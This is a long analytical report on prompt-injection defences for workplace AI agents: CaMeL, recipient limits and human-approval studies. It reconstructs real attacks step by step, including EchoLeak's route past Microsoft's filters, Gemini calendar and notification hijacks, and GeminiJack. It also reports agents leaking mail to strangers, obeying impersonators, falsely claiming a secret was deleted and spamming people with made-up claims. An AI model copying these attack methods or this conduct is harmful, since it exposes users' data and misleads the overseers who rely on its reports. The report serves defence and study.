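CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. The manager's address came from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. Before the program sends the email, a rule in ordinary code checks the labels. If the address isn't on the company's trusted list, the software blocks the message or asks Ana. Another rule can check whether the recipient may read the seating plan.

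The rules work even if the attacker fully controls the quarantined model's output, but somebody has to write and update them. They also can't verify that a value is true. If a planted line changes the number of guests from 80 to 800, CaMeL may pass on the wrong number, labeled as coming from an untrusted source.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

AgentDojo tests agents on simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, with or without hostile text in the material they read. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

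Later tests were less favourable. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49. It did best in the Workspace group, which covers email, calendars and files, completing 28 of 40 tasks. They also tested their own extension of CaMeL, and found 17 harmless tasks that both versions blocked for breaking a security rule. Both versions failed another 22 because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix.

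*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's security rules halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a score of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, another benchmark. One likely difficulty is that CaMeL writes its plan before the agent has read anything. That works for correcting a venue, but to find out why this year's event cost more, an agent has to read one document before it knows which to open next.

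Newer designs have recovered much of the lost usefulness. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* can plan in several rounds and did about as well on AgentDojo as an unprotected agent, but it still needs detailed rules about which data the agent may share. With its own rules on, an agent built by Garby and colleagues was as useful as CaMeL with its rules off. Attacks succeeded in only two of the 1,296 runs in which the agent was attacked.

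Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak a secret. CaMeL's software can retry a job after the rules block it, and whether they block an attempt can depend on the secret. An attacker who forced many retries could work out the secret one bit at a time. To rule out such leaks, the researchers built their agent on a programming language whose security properties they had proved by computer.

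CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before the agent acts. A company could use it to require a person's approval at some point before any email goes to an outsider. If the plan lacks that step, the software sends the privileged model a description of the problem, and the model tries to repair the plan. Checking the plan first avoids some cases where an agent stops partway through a job, such as after sending only half the invitations. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules about the order of steps, which CaMeL isn't designed to express.

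The Gemini agent can also divide a job among sub-agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together. Developers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to process the output before seeing any of it. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time task, but it might be a larger one for a company with dozens of connected systems. The Gemini agent may not include CaMeL at all.

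### When the email is the only request

CaMeL relies on a trusted request, such as the one Ana types. If the Lisbon venue emails the agent a question at midnight, that email may be the only request. The privileged model then has to read it to know what to do, which lets the sender influence the plan. An undated blog post, *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection*, calls this the "data requires action" failure.

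The software could keep a list of permitted senders, treating messages from Ana and her team as requests and messages from everyone else only as data. An attacker using a stolen account would still get past the list. Since Ana's own messages may include other people's text, the software would ideally give the privileged model only what she wrote and send attachments and quoted messages to the quarantined model. But email programs mark quoted text in different ways, so the software would sometimes divide a message wrongly.

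A company could instead prepare plans for a fixed set of tasks. The quarantined model would read the venue's email, choose from a short list such as "invoice", "change of date" or "other", and fill in a few fields. The interpreter would then run the plan for that task, while anything marked "other" would go to a person. A hostile email could still get the agent to choose the wrong task or enter a false date, but it couldn't add a new task that sends out the attendee list. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that recommends the same general approach of preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The drawback is that companies buy a general agent partly to handle requests nobody anticipated.

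The third possibility is for a person to start every job. The venue's email would wait until morning, when Ana could ask the agent to answer the question about parking and ignore everything else. This fits CaMeL best, because her instruction is the trusted request and the email is data. But the agent then can't do much with outside mail overnight, apart from sorting it.

Fixed tasks seem best for routine supplier mail, because they don't depend on the sender being honest or on someone being available. For unusual messages, it is safer to have a person start the job.

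### Simpler limits on mail and files

Even if a company cannot rebuild its agent around CaMeL, it can control who can email the agent and what the agent can do.

Accepting only internal mail keeps strangers from writing to the agent directly, but untrusted text can still reach it when colleagues forward suppliers' messages or share documents that outsiders wrote. Calendar invitations may also carry such text. This limit suits an agent that prepares internal reports much better than one that organises events with outside venues.

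A filter such as Model Armor removes none of Willison's three conditions, and attackers who adapt can often get past it. Willison considers even a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security.

Limits on recipients are stronger because ordinary software can enforce them. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes such a limit in a tool that connects AI assistants to Proton's email service. The tool records where each address first appeared. It lets the assistant write to an address from a message's header, such as the sender's, but blocks one that has appeared only in the body of a message or an attachment. If a planted passage persuades the assistant to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address, the tool won't send them.

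The rule has an important gap for a mailbox that accepts outside mail. Anyone who emails the agent appears in a header, so the agent may write to them. An attacker can ask for the attendee list in a reply without mentioning a second address. If an administrator maintained a list of approved recipients, a stranger couldn't get the attendee list this way, but someone using an approved supplier's stolen account still could.

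An approved recipient can also receive the wrong data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into the report. The agent then sends the auditor an ordinary-looking file, and a check on the recipient finds nothing wrong.

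Considus also offers a setting that removes the sending tools, leaving the assistant able to sort mail and write drafts. Removing a tool is safer than telling a model not to use it, because hostile text can change a model's decision but can't give it a tool it doesn't have. The person who sends a draft still has to notice anything in it that shouldn't be there.

Making the agent a Viewer in Drive is an easy way to give it read-only access to shared files. A hostile email then can't get the agent to alter or delete them, which is valuable for a price list or a table of suppliers' bank details. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read an attendee list can copy it into a message.

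### What people notice when an agent asks for approval

Almost every proposal includes human confirmation, and according to an unconfirmed report, Google will require it before agents send mail. Confirmation works only if the person notices the dangerous request, and experiments so far suggest that people often don't.

The largest study of whether people refuse an agent's dangerous requests concerns programming. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Anthropic's coding agent, which asked permission to run commands. During the session, the researchers replaced one of these requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

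Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most of these approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Still, one would expect fatigue to cause the decline over a session, and an agent that handles a busy mailbox could easily ask for 50 approvals a day.

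In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requested commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, and people may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about dozens of small ones. Ana might therefore do better to approve the events agent's plan for the week's invitations than to approve each message separately.

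*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do; some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and surveys, concludes that software workers who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work, rather than growing trust.

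People are also poor at noticing that an agent has already been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hostile email made a mail agent send out private information and delete the evidence. Across the tasks, only 8.6% of participants who saw just a general warning at the start noticed anything odd. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others, perhaps because they concentrated on the quality of the agent's work.

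A better approval request can help considerably. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which were harmful, and varied the information the volunteers saw.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
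| The details, the user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequences could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version. Even with the best version, reviewers let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The volunteers also didn't experience the monotony of a real mailbox, where nearly every request is harmless.

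For the attendee list, Ana might ordinarily see a request to approve a reply to the venue with one attachment. A better request would also show that the attachment contains guests' phone numbers, that it came from the planning folder, and that her instructions covered only the room layout. Software would have to supply those facts from its own records, because a misled agent might describe the attachment incorrectly. The agent might also fake the approval. In the Considus tool, the assistant itself reports that the user has confirmed a message, so Considus calls this check "a speed bump and not a wall."

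*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes a trade-off between fatigue and security. Asking people to approve every action wears them out, while letting them choose "always allow" gradually widens what the agent can do unsupervised. Screening requests by risk could avoid both problems, but the survey found no product that did this in May 2026. Anthropic's automated check now does something similar for code.

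Hossain and colleagues also tested automatic screening. Their software tracked which data had gone into each file and blocked actions that broke the user's limits or that it couldn't assess. With one model, harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed legitimate jobs fell from 104 to 100 in another 120 runs. The screening worked less well when records were missing. A sensible design would have software block the clear violations and people decide the uncertain cases, which should leave people far fewer requests to read.

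### One supplier invoice

Suppose a criminal has taken over the Lisbon venue's email account and sends the events agent a PDF invoice for room hire. The agent's job is to record the invoice and pass it to the accounts department. The invoice lists a new bank account, the criminal's. It also contains hidden instructions to send the attendee list, either to an unfamiliar address or in a reply to the venue.

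The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The table covers each measure by itself, on the assumption that the hidden passage would mislead the agent without it.

| Measure | List sent to a new address | List sent in a reply to the venue | Payment to the false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal mail only | Stopped, unless a colleague forwards the invoice | Stopped, unless a colleague forwards the invoice | Not stopped if a colleague forwards the invoice |
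| Permitted senders, including the venue | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Model Armor or a similar filter | Might be stopped | Might be stopped | Probably not stopped |
| Approved recipients, including the venue | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Read-only folders | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped, but the agent can't change the stored bank details |
| A separate invoice agent with no guest data | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
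| A fixed invoice task with CaMeL's separation | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped without a check on the bank details |
| A person approves each email | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

Most of the measures don't stop the false bank account, because this fraud doesn't need prompt injection. The agent can do its job perfectly and still pass a fraudulent invoice to the accounts department, as a human assistant might. Software could catch it by comparing the account number with the one the company has on file and holding the invoice if they differ. Someone should then phone the venue, using a number from the company's own records, because the criminal could have changed the one on the invoice.

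Using a separate agent for invoices is probably the simplest way to protect the attendee list. The agent needs the purchase orders and the suppliers' details, but not the planning folder. If it also has a fixed task and can send mail only to the accounts department, the criminal can do little with the hidden passage. The criminal could still try to use the passage to change the amount on the invoice, so the software should also check that amount against the purchase order.

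## Flaws found in workplace assistants already in use

The invoice attack is hypothetical, but researchers have used the same kind of hidden text against AI office assistants that companies had already bought. None of the published cases involves the Gemini coworker agent, but several involve Google products that read the same mail, calendars and files.

### One email to a Copilot user

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office applications. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Copilot. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker needed no account at the company, because Copilot could read the employee's mail and every file the employee could open.

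In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack. The email was worded as a routine business request to a person, which got it past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. It then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. If Copilot's search pulled the email into the prompt along with internal documents, the email's instructions could lead the model to copy sensitive details into a web address in its answer.

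Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. Microsoft removed ordinary outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The researchers used that format for an image because the application loads images automatically. Another rule blocked images from unapproved websites, so they routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. When the service fetched the attacker's address, the stolen text appeared in the attacker's server logs.

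Security researchers call this a *zero-click* attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question, but that is part of using it normally. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the employee would have noticed a broken image at most.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its account on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

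In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. The earlier attacks usually needed a click. EchoLeak needed no click and got past three defences in a row, each of which would have stopped a simpler attack.

A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked on Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks, when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions led the tool to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have detected it. Google's coworker agent also runs on Google's servers, so a company investigating such a leak would depend on Google's logs.

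### Calendar invitations and shared files

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attacks on the Gemini web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. The researchers planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, and sometimes in the subject lines of emails. When a user asked Gemini about upcoming events, its calendar tool returned the titles and the model read the instructions in them. In the demonstrations, Gemini deleted an appointment, opened the windows of a connected home, started a Zoom video stream and sent the titles of six meetings to an outside website.

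The researchers didn't demonstrate all 14 attacks. For planting false information in Gemini's memory, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they described a self-spreading email worm only as something an attacker could build from the other attacks.

Google had designed Gemini so that its calendar component couldn't start its home-control component directly; only the main model could. The researchers got around this by using the planted text to tell the main model to wait until the user said something like "thanks". Many of the attacks therefore needed the user to ask an ordinary question and then reply politely. The invitation also had to reach the calendar, which depends on whether the user's calendar automatically adds invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those the user has responded to.

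Nassi and colleagues tested the attacks only on their own accounts and reported them to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had added more user confirmations, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded them working on its live products. The researchers rated ten of the 14 threats as high, very high or critical. They estimated that their proposed defences would bring all 14 down to medium or lower, but they didn't repeat the attacks against those defences.

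GeminiJack, the third major case from 2025, is more relevant to the coworker agent because it affected Gemini Enterprise, one of the places where the new agent runs. The security company Noma found that an attacker could plant instructions in a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email. An employee could later set off the attack by searching for something like the company's budgets, because Gemini Enterprise would retrieve the planted item along with the genuine ones. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reported that the attack required no user interaction beyond the search, so the employee never had to open the planted item.

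The search ran with the employee's permissions, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* (2025). An attacker could therefore have taken emails, calendar entries and documents the employee was allowed to see. Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reported that Google had resolved the flaw by November. Noma published its findings in December.

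SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (January 2026) described another calendar flaw, found by the security company Miggo. This time the planted text was in an invitation's description, and it could get Gemini to reveal details of private meetings. Google had already fixed that flaw too.

Planted text can also come from a connected business system. The Hacker News (2026) cites ForcedLeak, in which Noma hid instructions in a Salesforce web form and used them to extract customer records. Companies can connect the Gemini agent to Salesforce, so the agent's administrators would have to consider who can fill in the company's web forms as well as who can email the agent.

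### A yes to a question the user never heard

Google's defences against the calendar attacks worked at first. SafeBreach, a security company that had taken part in the calendar research, retried the earlier technique of making Gemini wait for a "yes" or "thanks", and Gemini refused every time. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the company's researchers then got past the new check.

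The researchers inferred from their tests that Gemini compared the user's reply with its own last message. If Gemini had just asked whether to open the window, "yes" counted as permission. They therefore made Gemini ask that question in a way the user wouldn't notice. In one version, the question was in a language the user didn't speak. In another, it was in the text of a link, which Gemini's voice assistant displayed but didn't read aloud. Gemini then asked aloud whether the user was still there, and the user's "yes" opened the window.

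The planted text arrived in a phone notification from an application such as WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. The victim only had to ask Gemini to read out new notifications and then answer its question. An attacker could also make Gemini read out a false message as if it came from one of the victim's real contacts, without knowing the contact's name in advance. The researchers saved a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's messages every evening, two things they had not managed in the calendar study.

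The demonstration of a Zoom video stream was partly staged. The researchers set up the test phone so that SafeBreach's web address led to their own server. A real attacker would have needed a website that Google's Safe Browsing service rated safe, which SafeBreach argues is easy to get.

SafeBreach reported the attacks on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped them. It is unclear from the report whether anyone else had used them. The main lesson for a coworker agent is that if it treats a colleague's "yes" in a chat as permission, an attacker may be able to change what the "yes" refers to. A separate approval form that the agent can't write would be harder to exploit in this way.

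Google doesn't expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection. Writing for its AI security team, Gavish (2026) called it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on" in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

### When the model isn't at fault

The most serious Google flaw published in 2026 was in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service for building chatbots, such as customer support bots. It did not involve prompt injection. Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) reported that all the chatbots in one customer's project that used Code Blocks ran them in a single shared environment.

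Someone with permission to edit one chatbot could add a Code Block that replaced the program that ran everybody's Code Blocks. The attacker's version could copy the other chatbots' conversations and insert its own replies, such as a request to sign in again, to collect passwords. The attacker could restore the original Code Block afterwards so that the chatbot's settings looked normal. Google's customer logs didn't record the replacement.

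Varonis, a data security company, tested this only in its own Google Cloud environment. It reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Varonis knew of no attacks, and Google knew of no sign that any customer had been compromised, according to eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls*. But the logs omitted the crucial step, so a company could have struggled to detect an attack.

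Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a different problem in Agent Engine, a Google Cloud service for running AI agents. Each agent used a service identity, a software account that Google set up automatically with default permissions. An attacker who took control of one agent could use that identity to read all the data in the project's Cloud Storage, Security MEA reported. Google updated its documentation and issued guidance on reducing the risk, according to the OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026).

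A flaw made public in August 2026 involved two agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for programmers. According to PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, an attacker could put instructions in a proposed code change on GitHub. An agent with few permissions would read the proposal and pass the instructions to an agent with more permissions, which might then approve the attacker's code. Google fixed the flaw in July, about a month after the researchers reported it.

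### The main cases compared

| Case | Way in | What else had to happen | What an attacker could reach | Report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outside email | The employee asked Copilot a question | The employee's mail and files | About 4 months |
| Calendar invitations | An invitation or email | The user asked about events or mail, and often said thanks | Meetings, email subjects, phone applications, home devices | About 4 months |
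| GeminiJack | An email, invitation or shared document | An employee ran a search | Mail, calendars and documents open to the employee | About 5 months |
| Phone notifications | A message from any of several applications | The user had Gemini read notifications and said yes | Phone applications, home devices, Gemini's memory | About 3 months |
| Rogue Agent | Permission to edit one chatbot | Customers used the chatbots as usual | Conversations with other chatbots in the project | About 7 months |

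### Whether a separate account would have helped

A separate account would have reduced the amount of data an attacker could steal through EchoLeak. If the same email had reached Ana's events agent, the attacker could have obtained the planning folder but not the salary folder. But the attack might have been easier, because Copilot had to wait for an employee's question and had no way to send mail, while a coworker agent can start work when an email arrives and may be able to reply to the attacker. ShadowLeak would have differed in much the same way, exposing the agent's mailbox instead of a person's whole inbox.

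Most of the dramatic results of the calendar attacks required control of a person's phone or home. A coworker agent doesn't need that control, so giving it a separate account would have prevented those results. A separate account wouldn't have stopped attackers from deleting a team's appointments if colleagues had let the agent edit their calendars. The flaw Miggo found would have exposed only the calendars the agent could access, but an agent that arranges meetings may have access to dozens.

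The agent's narrower access would also have reduced the loss from GeminiJack, unless an administrator had connected the agent to a company-wide search through an account with broad access.

The notification attack used a personal phone, so it wouldn't have reached a coworker agent in that form. But a false memory could do more harm in a coworker agent than in Ana's own assistant. If the events agent stored a false fact, it could mislead her whole team, including people who never saw the message the fact came from. If it remembered a criminal's bank account as the Lisbon venue's, it might give the account number to whoever next asked how to pay the venue.

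Giving each chatbot its own account wouldn't have stopped Rogue Agent, because the attacker's code ran in the same environment as the other chatbots' code and could read their conversations without signing in as any of them. The fix had to be in Google's system. There is no evidence that coworker agents share an environment like this, but their customers couldn't easily check whether they do.

The Agent Engine flaw is the best evidence that a separate identity is not protection in itself. The agent already had its own identity, and that identity's default permissions caused the problem. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. Giving the two agents in the GitHub case separate accounts would not have helped either, because the stronger agent was a confused deputy.

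### How far the cases can be trusted

A demonstration shows that an attack worked at least once on the product as it was that day, but not how often future hostile emails will succeed. The ShadowLeak researchers reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests after they had perfected the attack, so that rate doesn't indicate a typical attacker's chances.

Researchers also have good reasons to choose famous products to examine, and Google pays rewards for reported flaws. Aim, Noma, Miggo, SafeBreach and Varonis are security companies, which gain publicity from an alarming discovery with a memorable name. Their technical findings can still be right, and the vendors fixed the flaws they reported. But the number of published flaws in Google's assistants is weak evidence of whether they are safer than Microsoft's, and a product with no published flaws may have been examined less.

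SafeBreach reported that Google's earlier fix blocked the old technique every time, then described a new technique that succeeded. Its account is unusually useful because failed attacks rarely get their own reports.

No real victim of these attacks is publicly known, but that is less reassuring for attacks designed to leave few traces. An EchoLeak victim would probably have noticed nothing, and only Microsoft could have searched for the attack across all its customers.

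Vendors usually fix a flaw before researchers publish it, so most of these attacks no longer work as described. Until the fix, customers were using a vulnerable product without public warning. In the five cases in the table, the fix came three to seven months after researchers reported the flaw.

By early December 2026 nobody had published a flaw in the Gemini agent, but the same delay makes this hard to interpret, because the agent had been in private preview for only two months. Noma published GeminiJack about six months after finding it. If someone reported a similar flaw in the Gemini agent on the day it launched, the public might not hear about it until April 2027. *Почта, документы, календарь и код в одном агенте* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language launch report, describes it as a single tool for mail, documents, calendars and code, so the agent combines several entry points that researchers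 have already used in attacks.

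## What happened when agents had their own mailboxes

Most of the published flaws were in assistants that worked through a person's account. A few research projects have given agents their own mailboxes and left them running for weeks among real people. Two of these are the closest public evidence of how a coworker agent might behave. Researchers in one project tried to make the agents fail. In the other, the agents bothered strangers with email even though nobody had set out to trick them.

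### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers used six agents and were free to try to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, memory files and other tools. Four agents used the language model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had Proton email accounts and also talked to people and each other on Discord, a group chat service.

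Each agent had an *owner*, the person who set it up and could change its permissions. Its standing instructions named the owner, but it had no reliable way to check who was writing to it. The agents answered routine emails themselves and referred suspicious ones to their owners. They could also run commands on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instruction files.

The agents were less independent than this suggests. Their scheduled tasks often failed to start, so people triggered most of the agents' actions. People also had to do much of the mailbox setup.

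Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong. One successful attempt was enough for a case study, and they didn't document every failed attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their results.

### Mail given to the wrong person

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. In the clearest case involving email, a researcher complained that an agent called Ash had mishandled his messages. He told it he was running late and asked for a list of every email since the previous day so he could pick out the ones he needed. Ash gave him a file listing 124 emails, with senders' addresses and subject lines. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, Ash gave him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him.

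The researcher got the emails without hidden instructions or a stolen password. A separate account wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the emails were in the agent's own mailbox. A company can limit which folders it shares with an agent, but everyone who writes to the agent adds to what it can reveal. After a few months, Ana's events agent might hold guests' dietary requirements and price quotes from three competing venues. One of those venues could ask the agent for its messages about room prices and might receive the other venues' quotes.

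Another agent, Jarvis, managed a fictional owner's mailbox, so it was more like an assistant with delegated access. The researchers had planted a US Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mail. When a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number, Jarvis refused. When he asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number.

Ash also gave a false report about its own mailbox. A researcher who had emailed it a secret asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after she approved a more drastic step, it reset its entire email setup. It lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on Proton's server, where Ash's owner found it. A company that asks an agent to delete a customer's data should therefore check the mailbox rather than rely on the agent's report.

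### Impersonating the owner

Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent ID number. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash compared the ID numbers and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, Ash deleted the files containing its memory and settings, changed its name and gave him administrative access.

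After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, falsely warning that a man it named was dangerous. Within minutes, people were asking the researcher about the message. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there happened to be suspended.

The sender's name in an email is just as easy to copy. A coworker agent has better information, because Workspace identifies the account that sent an internal email or Chat message. That helps only if ordinary software checks the account in every channel before the agent acts. If the check covers email but not comments in a shared document, an impostor can use the comments.

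In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write rules for the Discord server in a shared document and to save the link in its memory. He later edited the document to add "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. Ash followed the new rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it sent one of them the link without being asked. A company that reviews a supplier's document before sharing it with a coworker agent could still have this problem if the supplier can edit the document afterwards.

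### What the agents resisted

The same agents resisted many attempts that looked more like attacks. Ash rejected more than 14 variations of injected instructions, including some in images and some in encoded text. An agent also refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in a stored email, although it had already revealed the number.

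In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, the two agents that used Claude, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the impostor would have answered, and the real owner would have had no way to convince them.

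Doug and Mira did help each other on another occasion. A researcher separately asked both of them to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira complied. When they later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira adopted Doug's stricter approach.

The agents were generally better at recognising a suspicious message than at judging whether an ordinary one came from someone entitled to ask. This is a problem in an office mailbox, where almost every message looks ordinary. The successful defences are also weak evidence of safety. Shapira and colleagues report that several people failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded.

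### Unsolicited email from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a US non-profit. Since April 2025 it has given AI agents their own computers, a group chat and broad goals, such as raising money for charity. Each agent also has a Google Workspace account, so its mailbox is more like a coworker agent's than the Proton accounts were.

In November 2025, AI Digest reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or made-up claims. An earlier version of the post said the agents had "sent" the emails, but the agents had invented most of the addresses, so many of the messages probably never reached anyone.

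On Christmas Day, the organisers gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found an address for Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, in public records of changes to Go's code. Six minutes later it had sent him a long thank-you message. It had already written to two other programmers that morning. Pike responded in a public post, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

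The agents sent hundreds of such emails, according to an AI Village summary that It's FOSS quotes in *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. The agents then began work on a system that would let people choose to receive thanks.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used transcripts that AI Village publishes to work out how an agent came to email Rob Pike. The transcripts showed the agent's goal, how it found the address, and each step it took to write and send the message. A mail log would have shown only that the agent's account had emailed Pike.

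The organisers first tried to solve the problem by telling the agents not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, who helped create AI Village, told Willison that they had added this rule to the agents' prompt and also sent it to them as a message. He acknowledged that they should probably have done so earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations as part of a project on poverty. He thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time, but people had reacted more negatively than the organisers expected.

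Willison first thought it would be better to turn off the agents' email accounts. He then realised that agents with unrestricted web browsers could open new accounts elsewhere, so the organisers would also need to give them an instruction. A company whose agent doesn't have an unrestricted browser could simply remove the agent's mail tool.

A limit on the number of emails would have done little in November. Three hundred emails from four agents over 14 days is about five per agent per day, which is less than many employees send. A rule requiring a person's approval before an agent first wrote to any outside address would have been more effective, and would still have let the agent answer people who had written to it.

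### Strangers can start the conversation

An agent with a mailbox can receive email from people who have no account at the company and no other way to reach its systems. They can use up the agent's time and storage even without tricking it. In the laboratory, one researcher disabled an agent's mail server by sending the agent about ten emails with large attachments, and the agent did not warn its owner.

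The stranger may also be another agent. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an unprompted email from an agent promoting its research. The message described a study of 257 website registration forms, eight of which contained instructions meant to catch bots. It gave him a way to verify the sender and invited replies. A company's agent may receive similar messages and answer them with no person involved on either side.

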